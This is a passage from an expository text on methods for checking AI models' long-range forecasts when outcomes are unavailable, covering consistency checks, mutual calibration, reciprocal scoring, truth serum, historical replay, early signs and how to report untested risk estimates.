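A game can supply the missing outcome, because a researcher can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. Lee and colleagues tried this in two pilots, one switching a civilization's government to a republic and the other giving it 500 gold. They report a small average gain for all nine models, between 0.01 and 0.06, when the forecasts took the change into account, and they call the pilots demonstrations rather than a full test. They also suggest replaying the same position many times with different random events. Researchers could then compare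 a forecast of 30 percent with how often the event happened from that position, which they cannot do with an election or the release of an AI model.

Freeciv's rules never change, and its computer players also follow fixed rules, so the simulation removes drift as well as delay. A model could become very good at forecasting the game, and even at predicting the effects of a change of government, without ever dealing with the kind of change that the tournament's forecasters faced in 2022, when the pace of AI progress was about to make their experience a poor guide.

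## What can be checked without outcomes

Nobody can score a forecast about 2046 yet, or ever score one about a release that the developer cancelled. People can still compare such a forecast with the judge's other answers, other judges' answers, or proxy outcomes. Each comparison exposes some errors, but a badly wrong judge can pass any of them.

### Whether the numbers fit together

Suppose a model gives each of the two main candidates in an election a 60 percent chance of winning. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and a bettor can profit from the mistake. If the model bets at its own odds, it will buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the first candidate wins for 60 cents, and a similar ticket on the second candidate for another 60 cents. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar.

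Less obvious mistakes also cost money. Suppose a model gives a 20 percent chance that someone will steal a company's AI system this year, a 50 percent chance that an attack will follow if they do, and a 4 percent chance of a theft followed by an attack. The last figure should be half of 20 percent, or 10 percent. The bettor can make three bets at prices the model considers fair:

| The bettor's side of each bet (gains in cents) | No theft | Theft, no attack | Theft and attack |
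|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for 4 cents a ticket worth $1 if there is a theft and an attack | −4 | −4 | +96 |
| Sells for 10 cents a ticket worth 50 cents if there is a theft | +10 | −40 | −40 |
| Sells for 50 cents a ticket worth $1 if an attack follows a theft, with a refund if there is no theft | 0 | +50 | −50 |
| Total | +6 | +6 | +6 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a bettor can guarantee by trading against the forecasts. The trades follow a logarithmic rule, so the bettor profits more from errors near 0 and 100 percent. Answers of 50 and 40 percent to a question and its opposite total 10 points short of 100, as do answers of 89 and 1 percent, but the second pair gives the bettor more than five times the profit. This measure suits questions about disasters, where the difference between 1 and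 11 percent matters a great deal.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built from eight language models from 2024. They then tested whether the less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores on questions whose answers were known by August 2024.

| Check | What it requires | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
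|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no more than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on an academic exam | | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure of inconsistency predicted it better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation probably arises because stronger models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

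The conditional check may be more informative than the negation check because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who says 50 percent to every question passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, because 50 percent for A and 50 percent for B given A imply 25 percent for A and B together, not 50 percent.

Making a judge consistent doesn't make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to bring them closer to passing a check, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. In the theft example, raising the 4 percent to 10 or lowering the 50 percent to 20 would fix the inconsistency, but the check doesn't show which change is right. A model that gave 0.2 percent for a theft, 50 percent for an attack after a theft and 0.1 percent for both would pass the check, even if thieves succeeded one year in five.

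Developers could also train models to be consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position*, pointing out that developers can often check consistency without knowing the right answers. But they say training should generally include known answers too, to prevent trivial solutions.

Consistency checks are still worth running on almost any long-range forecast, because they take little effort and a failure proves that something is wrong. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a long-range forecast is accurate, since the correlations between consistency and accuracy come from questions that resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have written 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will help show whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

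### Correcting one model by another

Two models can contradict each other even if each is consistent. In an example from *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a strong model forecasts whether an investment will double in value. It assigns a probability of 10 percent in half of the cases and 70 percent in the other half, which averages to 40 percent. A weaker reference model assigns 50 percent every time.

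If the strong model is calibrated, the investment doubles in 40 percent of cases, the average of 10 and 70. If the reference is calibrated, it doubles in 50 percent. The two rates can't both be right, so at least one model is miscalibrated. Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated, and no pattern does so here.

If we know that the reference is the calibrated one, we can correct the strong model without seeing any outcomes:

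1. Let a be the true frequency in the cases where the strong model says 10 percent, and b the true frequency where it says 70. Since the overall frequency is 50 percent, a + b = 1.
2. The corrected forecasts should also add up to 1, so if the first is x, the second is 1 − x.
3. Choose the x that changes the strong model's forecasts least. For the Brier score, this means minimizing ½(x − 0.1)² + ½(1 − x − 0.7)².
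4. The minimum is halfway between 0.1 and 0.3, at x = 0.2. The corrected forecasts are therefore 20 and 80 percent.

The correction lowers the Brier score by 0.1(a + b) − 0.09, which is 0.01 whenever a + b = 1, so we can calculate the improvement without knowing a or b separately.

Kong and colleagues prove that if the reference model is calibrated, a correction guaranteed to improve the strong model exists exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. The guaranteed improvement equals the distance between the strong model's forecasts and the nearest forecasts compatible with the reference. The theorem covers the Brier score and other strictly proper scoring rules that meet some technical conditions.

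However, a judge can still be very bad after a guaranteed improvement. Suppose the investment doubles in 90 percent of the cases where the strong model said 10 percent, and in 10 percent of the cases where it said 70 percent. The correction improves the model's Brier score from 0.59 to 0.58, whereas saying 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The corrected model is now compatible with the reference, so comparing them further would reveal nothing wrong.

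The experiments used three families of small open models. In each family, the reference was the base model, and the strong model was the version with further training as an assistant. These are the results on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice academic questions:

| Model family | ECE of the reference | ECE of the strong model | After correction by the reference | After correction using known answers |
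|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

For two of the families, the correction did slightly better than a standard method that uses known answers, and accuracy hardly changed in any family. The correction helped much less for Llama, whose base model gave an unusually large share of low-confidence answers.

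The guarantee weakens if the reference is miscalibrated. In the investment example, if the true overall frequency is 45 percent instead of 50, the correction does not improve the Brier score. If it is 40 percent, the correction makes the score 0.01 worse. The correction helps only if the true overall frequency is closer to the reference's average than to the strong model's.

That condition is hard to meet for rare accidents. If a strong model's estimates average 1 percent and a reference's average 2 percent, someone would need good evidence that the true rate is above 1.5 percent before making this correction. Kong and colleagues suggest choosing the reference from prior knowledge or a small set of questions with known answers. Neither helps much with accidents from AI releases, since no model has a track record of predicting them.

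A reference that is calibrated by design may contain little information. Kong and colleagues shuffled the answer options at random, so that each of four options would be right a quarter of the time, and had an artificial reference give each option the same probability. Using this reference reduced expected calibration error (ECE) much less than using the base models did. The method is therefore most useful where outcomes exist but are hard to collect.

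### Scoring judges against one another

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question if nobody will ever score their answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding them for predicting one another's answers. The organizer recruits people with good records, divides them into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and unbiased has no better strategy than giving their own best guess at the truth. The organizer can score everyone as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about the next century.

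Karger and colleagues illustrate the main risk with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Serious modeling would give 500 million, a quick web search would give 100 million, and someone who made no effort might say zero. If each expects the others to say zero, zero is the best answer. But if two of them know that the third will always do the modeling, and all three expect careful work to lead to the same number, those two can win only by doing the modeling too.

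Rewarding forecasters for coming close to an expert panel's forecasts seems to work about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes drawn at random. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the third group's. On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

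This is good evidence about effort, but it comes from questions on which the superforecasters were accurate. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on harder questions. Two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2021 was 110,212, but the number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the teams for a mistake if both made it.

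Nobody can check the policy rankings directly, and later research gives them mixed support. It supports the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little. But they ranked stay-at-home orders as the most effective single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence that these orders worked. That ranking may still be right, because the forecasters considered a stricter order than most US authorities introduced.

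Reciprocal scoring can also penalize people for using information that others lack. An engineer who has seen an alarming test result would score better by leaving it out of the forecast if the other team hasn't heard of it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when a company keeps it secret.

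The economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, gives people with minority opinions a reason to state them. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

Here the predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 100 engineers say whether a safety filter would stop a determined attacker. Forty say no, but the group predicted that only 25 percent would. Answering "no" scores log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and answering "yes" scores log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

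Answering honestly is the better strategy because people who hold an opinion can treat themselves as evidence that it is common. An engineer who doubts the filter should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people share that doubt, which makes "no" the better answer. The argument requires a large group whose members start from similar beliefs and draw similar conclusions from their own opinions. Truth serum could help a company find out what its staff think of a safety case they feel pressure to endorse.

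The score can't reveal an honest mistake that everyone makes. Suppose all the engineers trust the filter and predict that everyone else will too. The predicted and actual shares are both 100 percent, so the score is log 1 = 0 whether the filter works or not.

Language models are especially prone to shared error. The 241 models put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10 percent on average, so a model among them that said 10 percent would do well under reciprocal scoring whatever the true risk. The problem is worse with two copies of one model, since each can predict the other's answer by giving its own usual answer. Karger and colleagues recommend anonymous teams to prevent friends from coordinating, but copies can give matching answers without communicating.

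Scoring judges against one another is therefore better for getting people to work hard and speak honestly than for testing calibration. It is probably most useful when the judges have good track records and different sources of information.

### Replaying past events

Shared opinion matters less when a tester scores forecasts against real events. The tester can ask a model about past events without revealing what happened next, and so score forecasts over 10 or 20 years in an afternoon. But the model's training data may include the outcomes.

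Even partial leakage can hide serious overconfidence. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 80 of 100 questions and states 100 percent confidence in them. It guesses at the other 20 with 90 percent confidence and gets 12 right. Its average confidence is 98 percent and its accuracy is 92 percent, so it looks overconfident by only 6 points, but on new events, where it would have to guess every answer, it would be overconfident by 30 points.

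In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not reliably stop it from using later knowledge. They tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, and the instruction left a 52 percent gap in performance between models that were supposed to ignore the answers and models that really didn't know them. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the influence of later knowledge, even when the written reasoning never mentioned a later event, so a tester who checks the reasoning for leakage could miss it. Models designed for reasoning were worse at simulating ignorance than the others, and Li and colleagues advise against tests of this type. An earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), found that such prompts had both potential and limitations.

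Testers can avoid this problem by using only events from after the model's training and keeping later news out of any search results, but this leaves only a short period to test. They could instead train a model on text written no later than 1990 and have it forecast the next 20 years, but the track record would be that model's, not that of the model a developer wants to consult today.

Some questions also lack suitable past cases. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts about pandemics before 2020, for which there were few comparable results. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so a judge who always put the risk at zero would get a perfect score on a replay of every past release. Replays are good for finding errors in judgments about recurring events, such as cyberattacks on companies, but they can't show whether a judge is right about the risk of something that has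 never happened.

### Early signs

An early sign is an event that resolves soon and should change the forecast of a later one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that by 2030 an AI system will run a large company without human help. The forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 12 percent if that happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk is then

0.4 · 12% + 0.6 · 2% = 6%

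In 2030, someone can score the 40 percent forecast, and the forecaster should then revise the estimate of the catastrophe to 12 or 2 percent, depending on the result. But nobody will have tested either estimate. A judge could forecast a hundred early signs with perfect calibration and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how likely the catastrophe is given those signs.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a way to choose signs that matter. They join several events into a tree, with the early ones at the start and the catastrophe at the end, and ask forecasters for a probability on every branch. They then calculate the following for each early event, leaving out a small technical term:

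evidence ratio = difference between the average forecasts with and without the event / typical disagreement among forecasters on each branch

If the average forecasts are 12 and 2 percent, and individual forecasts on each branch have a standard deviation of 4 points, the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. The ratio would be about zero for the winner of baseball's World Series. A useful sign must also be reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fears of nuclear extinction, but it is too improbable to be a good test. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but much less informative.

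The ratio measures how strongly forecasters believe the sign is linked to the catastrophe, and they may be wrong. Models soon passed tests that biosecurity experts had treated as signs of much greater risk, but novices with models did not clearly do better in the laboratory trial. An early sign can occur even if its link to the real danger is weak. Simulated deployments and strategy games also provide substitute outcomes, but again it is unclear how closely these resemble real ones.

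The best argument for using early signs is that policymakers can act in steps. Karger and colleagues cite economic models in which a series of short-range forecasts can replace a long-range one with acceptable losses, as long as people can change their decisions when new information arrives. Early signs are useful for deciding how strict to make a filter, because a developer can tighten it next month if attacks increase. They are less useful for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because nobody can take the weights back if the signs turn bad.

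### Reporting a probability that nobody has tested

If a model estimates a 2 percent chance that a release will lead to a serious accident, and these checks find no errors, the developer still has to decide how to present the estimate. "2 percent" on its own is easy to compare with other risks and to use in calculations, and someone could score it if the outcome ever became known. But it looks the same as a 2 percent from a weather forecaster, whose predictions have been checked against thousands of outcomes.

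Reporting a range, such as 0.2 to 10 percent, shows that the number is uncertain. The range needs an explanation, because it could be the spread of several models' answers or the results of different assumptions. The models' answers may be close together only because the models share a mistake. Nobody can check either kind of range against a single release.

For a single decision, a range may add little. If two equally plausible assumptions imply risks of 1 and 19 percent, the overall risk is 10 percent, and a developer who must decide today could use that number. The range is valuable if the developer has time to investigate, because it shows how much the estimate could change once they find out which assumption is right.

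Stating the assumptions behind an estimate lets readers test or replace them. Suppose a developer thinks that, without a filter, there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone would use its model in a deadly attack. A filter that stops 95 percent of such attempts reduces the risk to 0.05 percent, while a filter that stops half reduces it only to 0.5 percent. Testers can measure how well the filter works, even though they can't measure the original 1 percent. But a list of assumptions includes only the ones somebody noticed, and readers may forget that the estimate depends on them.

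A judge's record on similar questions is the most direct evidence of whether its probabilities are too high or too low. For example, a model might give a 2 percent chance of an accident, when software failures to which it gave the same chance happened 5 percent of the time. The developer should report the software record alongside the original accident estimate, not silently change the estimate to 5 percent, because the model's errors may differ on accidents. A long, impressive record on software may make readers trust the accident estimate too much, so the report should also say how many of the model's accident forecasts have known outcomes, even if the number is zero.

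Some people prefer not to give a number, since readers may give a percentage weight just because it is stated. If reasonable assumptions lead to anything from 0.01 to 30 percent, a single figure reflects the choice of assumptions more than the risk. But Karger and colleagues point out that the alternative to an explicit estimate is an implicit one. If one person uses "unlikely" to mean 1 percent and another uses it to mean 20, they may not notice that they disagree, and nobody can score their estimates later.

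An untested probability is probably worth reporting, as a range with its assumptions and record, when every value in the range supports the same decision or when the range shows what to investigate next. Otherwise, the developer can compare the evidence with a limit chosen in advance. Suppose it will release a model only if the risk of a serious accident is below one in 1,000. If one reasonable set of assumptions gives a risk of one in 10,000 and another gives one in 20, the developer can report that it has not shown the risk to be below the limit. This avoids presenting a guess as a measurement, but it strongly favors caution. A developer that demanded such proof for every conceivable accident would never release anything, so it still has to judge which accidents are plausible enough to count.
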